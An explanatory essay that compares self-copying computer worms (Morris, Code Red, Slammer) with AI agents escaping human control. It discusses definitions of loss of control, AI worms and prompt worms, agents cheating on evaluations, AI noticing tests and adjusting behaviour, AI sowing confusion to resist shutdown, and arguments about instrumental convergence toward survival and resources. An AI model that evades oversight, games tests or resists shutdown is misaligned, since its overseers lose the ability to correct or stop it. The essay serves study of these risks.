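# Is Losing Control of AI Like the Old Problem of Computer Worms?

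## Worms, AI agents and the comparison between them

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Either could run on other people's computers and be hard to stop, so worms are a natural comparison for AI that people have lost control of.

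The most damaging worms were small programs that followed fixed instructions and had no intelligence. Since such simple software did so much harm, the danger from AI may also lie in copying and speed, and intelligence may matter less than people suppose. Or a system that can pursue a goal may pose a different problem, and worms may be a poor guide to it.

### How a worm gets from one machine to the next

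Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over computers. Viruses and worms are both malware that copies itself. A virus attaches itself to another program or file and stays inactive until that program runs, according to the glossary entry *virus* from NIST, the US standards agency. A person therefore usually has to open something to activate it. A worm does not need to attach itself to anything. *Computer viruses*, from the engineers' association IEEE, describes worms as self-contained programs that move across networks by themselves.

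The definition of a worm varies. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) also includes the many early email worms that could not spread further until someone opened an attachment. The narrower definition, which covers only programs that spread without human action, suits a comparison with AI better because a program that never waits for a person can spread much faster.

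Suppose every computer in an office runs the same file-sharing program, and the program has a flaw, called a vulnerability. When a request arrives that is malformed in a certain way, the computer runs part of it as an instruction. A worm already on one machine sends such a request to another. The code that takes advantage of the flaw, called the exploit, lets the worm copy itself onto the second machine and start the copy. The new copy sends the same request to every other address it can find. It also carries out the payload, which is whatever else the worm's author programmed it to do, perhaps encrypting the files on the disk and displaying a demand for money. All of this happens without anyone in the office clicking on anything. One machine is not infected because its owner installed last month's update, a patch that corrected the way the program handles requests.

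Copying of this kind grows very quickly. If each infected machine infects one more every ten minutes, the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes, going from one to about a thousand in an hour and forty minutes and to about a million in three hours and twenty minutes. Real outbreaks slow down as fewer machines with the flaw are left to infect. The growth can do harm even without a destructive payload. Halstead and Righetti give the example of Melissa, a 1999 worm that left data alone but caused damage through the volume of its network traffic.

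Most exploits would not let a worm spread very far. Halstead and Righetti, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "elite exploit" for one that would. It needs no action by the user, lets the attacker run any code on a remote machine with administrator privileges or higher, and works on more than ten million systems. They consider writing such an exploit much harder than any other part of building a destructive worm. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate skills, which matters when interpreting reports that an AI "can hack". A zero-day vulnerability, one the software's maker does not yet know about, gives attackers the most freedom because no patch for it exists. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it needs time to write a patch and users take more time to install it, so a worm can still spread after a patch is available.

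### What an AI agent consists of

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text, and the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, store what it learns. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Some companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies.

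A model by itself only turns text into more text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this scaffolding. The harness and the model work in a loop. The harness sends the model the goal and a record of events so far. The model writes a next step, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. The record includes any failed commands, so the model can take account of them in its next step.

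Here, "goal-directed" means only that a system chooses actions for their expected effect on an outcome and changes them when they fail. The worm in the office isn't goal-directed, because when it meets a patched machine it sends the same useless request and moves on. Some worms do alter themselves after release, and Halstead and Righetti name Conficker as one. But a program can change its form by following rules its author fixed in advance, without regard to what would work better on the machine it is attacking.

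Copying an AI agent also takes more than copying a simple worm. The worm is one small program, and nearly any computer with the right flaw will run it. A complete copy of an agent requires the harness, the weights and hardware that can run them. A model with thirty billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up thirty gigabytes, and the receiving machine needs enough fast memory to hold it.

An agent can spread with less copying if only its harness moves to the new machine and sends its questions to a model somewhere else. If that model runs on a company's servers, the company can cut off the service. The model can also run on another captured machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a prototype that worked this way on an isolated test network. The prototype was an AI worm, meaning a worm that uses a language model to decide how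 to enter each new machine. A prompt worm copies even less, only a text message that leads one AI application, perhaps an email assistant, to pass the same message on to others.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pointed out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) that an AI running on many machines could pool what each copy had learned. Copies of a simple worm cannot do this, so ten thousand copies of the office worm would still have only the one technique they started with.

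### What "losing control" can mean

In discussions of AI, loss of control roughly means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop them. Definitions vary. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites, alongside others, the definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which concerns people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the system is outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

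*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviews existing definitions of loss of control and finds no agreement on whether the loss must be permanent or how intelligent the AI must be. It instead proposes three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

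The choice of definition can decide the comparison with worms before anyone looks at the evidence. If "program" replaces "model" in the European wording, a worm with no built-in way to recall it counts as a loss of control as soon as it is released. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, without reference to software, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a hospital that cannot open its patient records because a worm has encrypted them has lost some control, whether a person or an AI wrote the worm. Chin and colleagues accept that people can therefore lose control to AI far below superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. By contrast, a definition that covers only general-purpose AI excludes ordinary worms.

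It is more useful to ask, case by case, who wanted what the software is doing and who can still stop it.

A worm's maker wants it to copy itself, but cannot call it back once it has spread beyond their reach. This happened with the Morris worm in 1988 and NotPetya in 2017. According to Halstead and Righetti, NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it did severe harm around the world. It followed its instructions, even though it did more damage than its makers intended.

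When people use AI to attack, the attacker has control of the software. A criminal who sets an AI agent on a company's network gets the behaviour he asked for and can switch the agent off. Halstead and Righetti's scenario also involves a person using AI to attack. AI helps the person develop an elite exploit, and the person builds a worm around it. Halstead and Righetti leave out worms that can rework their own code as an agent would, so the finished worm need not contain any AI.

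An AI acting against its operators is a different case, because they never wanted the behaviour. If they also cannot stop it, it is a rogue agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how this might happen without anyone giving the system a harmful goal. Developers may set a goal that poorly represents what they meant, or the model may learn the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The mistake was harmless and the agent was far from rogue, but the experiment shows how a system can competently pursue a goal its makers never chose.

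A system can have an unintended aim without being out of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people with good enough safety measures might still control a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues objectives they did not intend. They also distinguish active loss of control, in which a system works around or resists oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer check them. The comparison with worms is of little help in understanding the passive kind, because it involves neither intrusion nor copying.

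One of these situations can turn into another. Someone could release an AI agent as a weapon, lose the means to recall it and then find it attacking targets they never intended. But evidence about one situation is weak evidence about the others. Criminals can use AI effectively without it disobeying them, and an agent can disobey in a laboratory without spreading. Replication is nearly the whole design of a worm, while Bengio and colleagues list it among seven capabilities relevant to loss of control of AI, along with deception, persuasion and evading oversight.

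### Two claims inside one comparison

The short forum post *Nonsuperintelligent AI threat* describes a hypothetical virus that could read the programs on a computer and work out how to break into them, without being generally intelligent. It raises the question of how much smarter than existing viruses such a virus would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Viruses so far have been more harmful than the annoyances the post takes them to be. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry, a 2017 worm, caused about $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, which plausibly makes them the costliest cyberattacks ever.

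Figures like these support the historical claim that simple self-copying programs have harmed people more than intelligent agents have. "Intelligent agents" here has to mean software, because intelligent humans planned and built NotPetya. The estimates also cover only economic costs. Within those limits, readers can check the claim against the record.

People who bring up the worms usually also predict that AI risk will follow the same pattern. If so, the AI systems to worry about are the ones that copy themselves fast, however little intelligence they have, and the defences that work against malware should provide most of the protection against AI.

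Even if worms have caused more harm than AI agents so far, it doesn't follow that agents are less dangerous. By 1905 horses had killed vastly more people than aeroplanes had, but nobody could have learned much about the safety of flying from that, because hardly anyone had flown. Similarly, worms have been causing trouble since the 1980s, while agents that can carry out long tasks on their own are only a few years old. We would expect these agents to have caused little harm so far whether or not they are dangerous.

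Past outbreaks also don't show which feature of the worms made them harmful. It may have been their simplicity, which kept them small and fast, or the fact that a great many machines had the same unpatched flaw. If it was the shared flaw, a more intelligent program with the same exploit might have done as much harm or more. The inference from worms to AI therefore needs a reason to think that the same feature will determine how harmful AI is, and that the pursuit of goals will add little. There may be such a reason, since thirty gigabytes of weights travel more slowly than a small program, but a list of past outbreaks doesn't provide it.

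If worms are a bad guide to AI, that alone doesn't show whether AI agents will be worse than worms or easier to deal with. They might be easier, for example, because they depend on scarce hardware that someone can find and unplug.

There are three main views of how AI agents compare with worms. The first is that replication and speed cause the harm, so AI matters mostly because it can help programs spread. The second is that goal-directed AI is a different problem, because a system that changes its methods when they fail may get past measures that would stop a worm, and may do damage without spreading at all. The third is that the two threats are merging, as people use AI to write worms and begin to put AI inside them. The views differ on what caused the damage from past worms, whether an AI can spread as fast as a simple program, whether AI agents escape control when nobody built them to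 spread, and whether defences against malware still work.

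## The view that replication and speed do the harm

The first argument for this view is that the time a worm needs to reach every vulnerable machine depends on how fast it sends out copies and how many such machines there are. Anyone who knows those two numbers can estimate the time without considering how clever the worm is.

### How fast a scanning worm spreads

Many worms find new machines by scanning, which means sending requests to internet addresses picked at random. The addressing system of the early 2000s had 2^32 possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. Suppose that N machines have the flaw and that each infected machine scans s addresses a second. A single scan has a chance of N/2^32 of reaching a machine with the flaw. At the start of an outbreak, then, each infected machine infects

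β = s × N/2^32

other machines per second. Later on, more and more scans reach machines that already have the worm. Once I machines have it, only a fraction 1 − I/N of the vulnerable ones are left, and the number of infected machines grows at the rate

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N).

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) derives this equation, in slightly different notation, to describe Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. The equation, known as the logistic equation, also describes an epidemic in a population where everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else. The derivation assumes that every infected machine scans at the same rate and that nobody repairs a machine during the outbreak. Neither assumption is quite true, but the curve fitted one organisation's record of Code Red traffic reasonably well.

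Early in an outbreak, I is tiny compared with N, so the term in brackets is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt = βI. The solution is exponential growth, I = I₀e^(βt), where I₀ is the number of infected machines at the start. The number of infected machines doubles when e^(βt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. Doubling the worm's scanning speed halves the doubling time, and so does doubling the number of machines it can infect.

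Code Red shows the effect of N, the number of vulnerable machines, on its own. Its author had programmed it to stop spreading at the end of 19 July, and it started again on 1 August with the same code. Staniford and colleagues estimated that each infected machine found about 1.8 others an hour the first time and about 0.7 the second. Since the code was the same, they inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier level. Owners had apparently fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines in eleven days.

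### Slammer

In January 2003 a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, attacked computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports about 75,000 infected addresses in the first half hour and estimates that each copy averaged about 4,000 scans a second early on. That makes β 4,000 × 75,000 divided by 4.3 billion, or about 0.07 per second, so one infected machine would need about 14 seconds to infect another. The number of infected machines would double sooner, in ln 2/0.07 or roughly 10 seconds, because each new copy starts scanning at once.

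The real worm spread somewhat faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), a preliminary report by the same researchers, gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one, for the first minute. Part of the gap may arise because the figure of 75,000 is a minimum. A fault in how the worm chose addresses hid some infected machines from the researchers. With about 88,000 vulnerable machines, the calculated doubling time would be 8.5 seconds.

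The preliminary report's figures aren't quite consistent, though. It equates a doubling time of 8.5 seconds with each copy infecting seven machines a minute, but at that rate the formula gives a doubling time of about 6 seconds. The 8.5 seconds may be the time one copy took to infect another machine. Even then, a back-of-the-envelope calculation comes within a factor of two of what happened.

A worm has to double about sixteen times to spread from one machine to 75,000, which takes a little over two minutes if it doubles every 8.5 seconds. Slammer took longer because its copies sent so much traffic that they used up the available bandwidth, and growth slowed after about three minutes. It still reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

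Slammer spread quickly because it was simple. Its whole program was 376 bytes, about as much data as a few sentences of text, and fitted into a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data. An infected machine could send these packets as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Code Red was about ten times larger and had to wait for each target to answer before it could continue. Moore and colleagues estimated that Slammer spread roughly a hundred times faster.

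Slammer caused harm without a destructive payload. The traffic from its copies cut whole sites off from the internet and crashed network equipment. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of their data-entry terminals. Moore and colleagues thought the effects would probably have been far worse if the worm had carried a malicious payload or attacked more popular software.

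The equation has no term for intelligence. The doubling time depends on the scan rate and the number of vulnerable machines, and a very crude program can scan quickly and have many vulnerable machines to infect. Moore and colleagues judged that Slammer's author was a decent but unremarkable programmer who borrowed much of the code from someone else's published exploit and made mistakes in the part that picked addresses.

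A similar mistake had mattered much more in the first version of Code Red, which never infected many machines because every copy worked through the same lists of addresses. The second version corrected the fault with better random numbers and had a different payload, but was otherwise almost the same program. It was no more intelligent than the first, yet it infected more than 359,000 machines.

Intelligence could still affect a worm's speed. s and N are constants in the equation because the author of a scanning worm settles both before releasing it. A program that found a second flaw during the outbreak would raise N, and one that could tell which addresses were worth trying would waste fewer scans.

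Planning by a worm's author can have a similar effect. *The math behind Flash Worms*, a blog post, quotes a 2004 paper in which Staniford and three co-authors simulated a version of Slammer whose author knew in advance where every vulnerable machine was. The simulated worm reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. So a simple program can spread far faster than even Slammer did, which is consistent with the first view, but the extra speed came from information that somebody would have to gather beforehand.

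### The Morris worm

Nobody ever found out who wrote Slammer or why. More is known about the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released on the evening of 2 November 1988. It was the first worm to spread across the internet, and it did a great deal of harm that he does not seem to have intended.

Morris wanted to show that security on computer networks was inadequate, according to the Second Circuit's judgment in his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991). He designed the worm to spread widely without attracting attention and to take up little of each computer's time. It had no instructions to delete or alter anyone's files.

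Some experts were less sure about the worm's purpose. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped fight the worm, called the motive a mystery in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991). He pointed out that the worm had no mechanism for halting its own spread, and thought Morris might have meant to clog the network. Fifteen years after the worm, *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) still treated its purpose as unknown. The absence of destructive code is fairly good evidence that Morris did not want to destroy data, but weaker evidence about whether he wanted to cause disruption.

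Morris knew that many copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so he had the worm check whether a machine already had a copy. He also worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to protect their machines, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven, and this safeguard caused the trouble.

The one-in-seven rule might have been harmless if copies had rarely arrived at the same machine, but Morris badly underestimated how often they would. A machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts to infect it in a single night from computers at Cornell alone. If all of them had reached the check, the rule would have left about thirty surplus copies. Morris had expected surplus copies to disappear when people shut their computers down, typically every week or two, but the copies piled up within hours.

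Spafford found further faults in the code. A copy that was due to quit because another was already running still did much of its password guessing first. The check for other copies could also fail on a heavily loaded machine, so the worm became less able to limit its copies as they multiplied. Around midnight, a computer at Princeton crashed under the load. At the University of Utah, a measure of the number of programs waiting to run, normally below 10 on that type of machine, rose to 100.

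Morris soon saw that the worm was copying itself much faster than he had expected, and contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 in the morning, Eastern time, Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list, with three brief instructions for stopping the worm. He added that he hoped it was a hoax. The message did not get through for well over 24 hours. The court blamed a clogged network, but Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* (1989) reports that the message got stuck at a gateway whose operators had shut it down to fight the worm. By the time it arrived, other people had worked out the repairs.

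The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is little more than a guess. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, traces it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Someone then reportedly applied that 10% to the whole internet, which had about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. Spafford's figure of under 5% of machines is consistent with that range.

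Estimates of the cost vary even more. Virus Bulletin, a trade magazine, reported that Cornell's commission of inquiry had dismissed a claim of $96 million as "grossly exaggerated and self-serving", and that most knowledgeable observers accepted $200,000. That figure looks too low, because two government laboratories alone put their losses at $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time, according to GAO. The Harvard researcher's range of $100,000 to $10 million is probably as precise as anyone can be. GAO found no lasting damage, although experts told the agency that a few changes would have let the program erase files.

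A jury convicted Morris, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued in part that the government had to prove he meant to cause a loss. The court held that the government only had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authorisation, so it could uphold the conviction without finding that he wanted to hurt anyone.

Morris's worm did harm because of one badly chosen number in a program that copied itself. The worm had no goals, and Morris apparently did not want the result. Much of the worry about AI concerns systems with goals their makers never chose, but an AI agent could cause similar trouble without such goals if it started extra copies of itself to finish a job sooner and someone had set the limit on copies carelessly.

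### The general argument

WannaCry and NotPetya cost far more than Slammer or the Morris worm, but both carried payloads that locked up people's data, so the two earlier worms are clearer examples of harm from copying alone. The argument drawn from them rests on general features of computers. Security researchers who studied the outbreaks made most of its points, but they were writing about worms, and applying the argument to AI is a further step.

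Copying software takes few resources. A burglar who wants to rob a thousand houses has to break into each of them, but an attacker only has to write a worm once. The victims supply the computers, electricity and network connections for every later copy, so the attacker's own resources hardly limit how far the attack can go.

Many computers also share the same flaws because they run the same software. In 1988 about three-quarters of the machines on the internet used some version of Unix, according to one Berkeley researcher's estimate in the GAO report. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that the more widespread a piece of software is, the more likely each scan is to find a target, so they expected worm writers to study the most common programs.

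Slammer's spread suggested that a worm can move quickly even through software that is not very common. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm able to infect 75,000 machines in ten minutes could infect a population of 20,000 in under an hour. This fits the equation, in which cutting N to about a quarter makes the doubling time roughly four times as long. Before Slammer, attackers had not thought such small populations promising for a scanning worm.

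Uniform software also helps defenders. Spafford noted that experts across the country could work on the Morris worm together and exchange repairs because they knew the same system. A patch written at Berkeley would work at Purdue, but unlike the worm, it needed someone there to receive, trust and install it.

Finally, people react more slowly than machines do. In 1988 the defenders had hours and still struggled. On the first morning Spafford's machines were so overloaded that he could not read the messages about the worm, and he blamed faulty hardware. A warning he sent at 8:18 a.m. reached the University of Maryland at 9 p.m. One set of patches arrived corrupted. According to GAO, many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the internet, which also made the repairs harder to get.

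Defenders had only minutes to stop the Slammer worm in 2003. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues considered a quick response. The blocking relieved the network but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached nearly every machine it could. Moore and colleagues saw no conceivable way for administrators to keep up with a worm that fast, and concluded that defences would have to be automatic. Researchers had known of the flaw since July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public. Slammer infected machines whose owners had not installed the patch.

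In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that cheap, freely available models might be months away from spreading by themselves across devices such as smart TVs and ovens, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The warning partly fits this argument, but even a one-gigabyte model is more than two million times as large as the Slammer worm.

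### Germs, predators and people

The same argument can be made from biology. Infectious diseases kill millions of people every year, far more than lions, crocodiles and sharks combined. Yet a virus has no brain, while a lion can stalk its prey and change its plan when the prey runs. On this reasoning, the ability to multiply is a better guide to danger than intelligence is.

Reasoning about germs seems to apply easily to software, because the same equation describes the spread of an epidemic and of a scanning worm. Orman makes a narrower comparison, writing that the Morris worm, like many human infections, did its harm through secondary effects on resources.

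One reply is that the species most dangerous to other species is the most intelligent one. Humans have driven many others to extinction, among them the dodo and Steller's sea cow. This was usually a side effect of seeking food or land, or of bringing rats and pigs with them, and the animals could do nothing to stop it. Counting deaths from lions would have been a very poor way to judge the threat from humans.

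The reply reveals a flaw in the comparison with predators. Every predator in it is less intelligent than the people it hunts, and people have fences, guns and the ability to warn each other. The low number of deaths comes from cases where the more intelligent side was defending itself, so it can't show what would happen if the attacker were more capable.

The reply has weaknesses too. Replication contributed to human dominance along with individual cleverness, because humans accumulated knowledge over thousands of generations and grew to number in the billions. Disease can also cause extinctions, and a fungus has wiped out a number of frog species. Smallpox is perhaps the fairest test of the two views. It killed people for many centuries before a planned vaccination campaign eradicated it, and the virus could not respond to the plan. But about 180 years passed between the first vaccine and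 the last natural case.

Germs are also less like simple worms than the argument requires. A population of bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug, whereas Slammer was as easy to block on the last day as on the first. Some of the danger from germs therefore comes from a kind of adaptation, even though no individual germ thinks. Spafford raised a related objection when two other researchers used the biology of viruses to argue about what to call the Morris worm. He warned that borrowed terms can be far more complicated in their own field than the borrowers realise.

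Germs can kill on an enormous scale without intelligence, but we can't tell from them how much worse the harm would be if something that multiplied could also plan.

### Reassurance and alarm from the same analogy

People use the comparison with malware both to reassure and to frighten. Those who want to reassure treat self-copying AI as one more kind of malware. They argue that security teams, which have dealt with malware for decades, should keep installing patches, blocking suspicious traffic and cleaning up infected machines. After Anthropic's warning, Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, called the threat "less novel than it seems". The warning also drew criticism for stirring up fear, according to the headline of *Anthropicが「AIワーム」を予告 「恐怖をあおる」との批判も* (2026), a Japanese technology column in クラウド Watch.

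The early outbreaks give this use some support. People had removed the Morris worm from most sites within about two days, with no crisis centre and no plan, and the internet recovered. But a familiar threat can still be serious. Slammer spread as it did because the owners of some 75,000 machines had not installed a patch, which is about as ordinary as security work gets. Even if AI-driven attacks turn out to be nothing new, people may handle them as badly as they handled earlier attacks.

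People who find the comparison alarming argue that an AI that had spread like a worm would be as hard to get rid of as the worms were. They are answering the common remark that if an AI became dangerous, someone could just turn it off. Nobody managed to turn off the worms, because by the time people noticed one, it was running on thousands of machines with thousands of different owners, and unplugging one machine did not stop it on the others.

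Worms have been persistent. Monitors recorded infection attempts from the Morris worm into early December 1988, a month after its release. Code Red had a built-in stopping time, but some infected machines with the wrong date on their clocks kept spreading it, which let the worm start up again the next month. It was still returning every month when Staniford and colleagues wrote about it in 2002, and it gained strength each time for reasons they could not explain.

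A worm survives like this mostly because it uses so little of a machine's resources. The owner of a neglected server may not notice a few kilobytes of extra software for years. A large language model and the hardware it needs would be much harder to overlook. The persistence of worms is therefore a reason to doubt that turning off one computer would be enough to stop an AI, but it is weaker evidence about whether people could find and shut down every copy.

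Both uses rely on selected parts of the history. Particular outbreaks have ended, usually within days, but malware in general has never gone away, so a person can draw either comfort or alarm from the same record. Both also depend on the premise that an AI outside human control would behave much as a worm does, with every copy repeating one attack until it ran out of machines with the flaw it exploits.

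## The view that goal-directed AI is a different problem

People who regard goal-directed AI as a different problem reject that premise. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A worm fails when defenders close its one way into a machine. A goal-directed system can look for another.
2. A capable enough system can also plan around the defenders. It can anticipate their response, hide, gather money and computers, persuade people to help it, and wait.
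3. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to do these things.
4. Some systems will do them on a scale that causes great harm, and people will not stop them in time.

If all this is right, such a system can do harm that its maker didn't write into it. Defenders would also learn much less from its scanning speed and the number of machines with a certain flaw, which were enough to predict roughly how Slammer would spread. The later premises are harder to defend than the earlier ones.

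### Looking for another way in

Once somebody patched a machine against Code Red, the worm could no longer infect it. A patch gives less protection against a system that can try other flaws. Suppose an attacker knows of ten flaws, and owners have fixed each one on 90% of machines. A worm that uses one flaw can enter 10% of the machines. If the fixes are statistically independent, only 0.9^10 of the machines, or about 35%, have all ten, so a system that tries every flaw can enter the other 65%. The real gap would be smaller, because people who install one patch tend to install the rest.

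An AI agent can add new methods while it is running. A worm has only the methods its author included before release, though there may be several, as in the Morris worm.

Today's agents look for other ways to complete a task when the obvious one fails. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces this to training, which rewards models for solving a problem by any means they can find, or at least for convincing people they have solved it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that agents often tried to cheat on its hardest tasks "in flagrant and elaborate ways that we believe humans would not consider".

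However, an agent that looks for another way into a machine may not find one, because the machine may have no other flaw that the agent can exploit. Each failed attempt also takes time and may alert someone. The first premise is true of existing systems, but it shows only that a patch protects less against them than against a worm.

### Planning around the defenders

Morris also tried to plan around the defenders, but his worm could not change its one-in-seven rule when the rule went wrong. A goal-directed program with the same aim, to spread widely without attracting attention, might have detected that it was making too many copies and stopped. It would have done less damage that night and been much harder to find. The ability to adapt makes the harm depend more on the program's goal and less on mistakes in its code, so it does not always make software more destructive.

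Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, described more ambitious planning in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. He said that an AI working against a company or a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If the government then tried to shut it down, he said, the AI could spread confusion, and an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from the AI, a government abusing AI or a technology company (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

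In his next lecture, Christiano moved from that scenario to existing AI systems, which he said can notice that someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. A worm may also behave differently in a laboratory if its author programmed it to. A model that works out for itself that it is being tested is harder to allow for, because nobody specified the signs it would respond to.

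### The comparison with botnet operators

One might object that intelligent people have been directing malware for decades. A botnet is a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely, and its operators do most of what the second premise describes. They change their code when antivirus programs begin to detect it, move to new servers, hire accomplices and lie low when the police investigate. This has led to a great deal of crime but no catastrophe.

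People who hold this view usually point out that botnets have few human operators, whom the police can arrest. If five people divided a botnet of 100,000 machines among themselves and spent one minute thinking about each machine, the work would take them more than eight working weeks, so in practice nearly all of the machines follow fixed instructions. AI agents running on every machine, or directing them from elsewhere, could work out how to get further into all of them at once.

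Arrests have a mixed record against botnets. Three men pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 to creating Mirai, a botnet made up largely of cameras and home routers, but one of them had already published the code, and other criminals kept using it. American prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev in 2014 with running a botnet called GameOver Zeus, and ten years later they still had not caught him. AI agents need chips to reason about 100,000 machines, so the authorities can look for chips as well as people.

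The history of botnets shows that adaptable attackers don't necessarily cause disasters. But botnet operators mostly wanted money, which gave them a reason to keep their victims' computers running and to avoid doing anything destructive enough to make governments try hard to find them. Whether an AI would hold back in the same way depends on its goals.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

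It isn't obvious why an AI built for a harmless job would hide, gather money or resist shutdown. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early answer in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that a harmless goal does not guarantee harmless behaviour, because advanced systems will develop certain "drives" unless their designers take care to prevent them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea in its best-known form in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. His thesis of instrumental convergence holds that some things would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the need for survival with a robot sent to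 fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it is switched off. Bostrom also held that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very clever AI would not necessarily care about people.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that something would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take time and might fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to make itself more intelligent or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

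To test how much of the thesis holds, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He gives each possible outcome a random score for how much the agent likes it, and assumes the agent picks the option with the highest expected score. In any one-off choice between two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, so it is no more likely to take more resources than to leave them alone.

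Gallow does find three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose options whose results are less uncertain, to keep its present desires, and to leave itself more choices later. The last bias comes from counting the options. Suppose the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for four more prizes, offered one a day. If we have no idea which prize it likes best, there is a one in five chance that today's is its favourite, so there is an 80% chance that it waits.

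But an agent that favours having more choices may still risk its own survival. Gallow describes a game in which the agent either takes a safe option, which ends the game, or plays a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, faces the same choice again. Many possible plans begin with roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so, other things being equal, an agent with random desires that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably choose roulette.

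Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals. Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible.

### A partial defence of convergence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks critics have missed some truth in the idea that artificial agents pursue power by default. He defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about. L(t) is the set of results open to the agent in situation t, where each result is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. The agent has more power in situation t₁ than in t₂ if L(t₁) contains everything in L(t₂) and more. The best result in the larger set can't be worse than the best in the smaller one, and for some goals it is better. An agent with random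 goals is therefore more likely than not to choose t₁.

Survival fits this definition quite well. An agent that survives can bring about roughly the same outcome as its destruction by doing nothing, and it usually has other options too. Money, energy and computing power may extend an agent's options in every direction. Tarsney proves that when they do, an agent with almost any goal will choose to have them and will accept at least a small risk to get them.

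Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow counts what the agent does as part of the outcome. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the world, even if it would have more computers afterwards. If outcomes are described this way, no option includes all the results of another, so Tarsney's comparison doesn't apply. An AI trained only to get results is plausibly closer to Tarsney's agent, but Gallow's description may fit better if the training also taught the AI to care about how it gets them.

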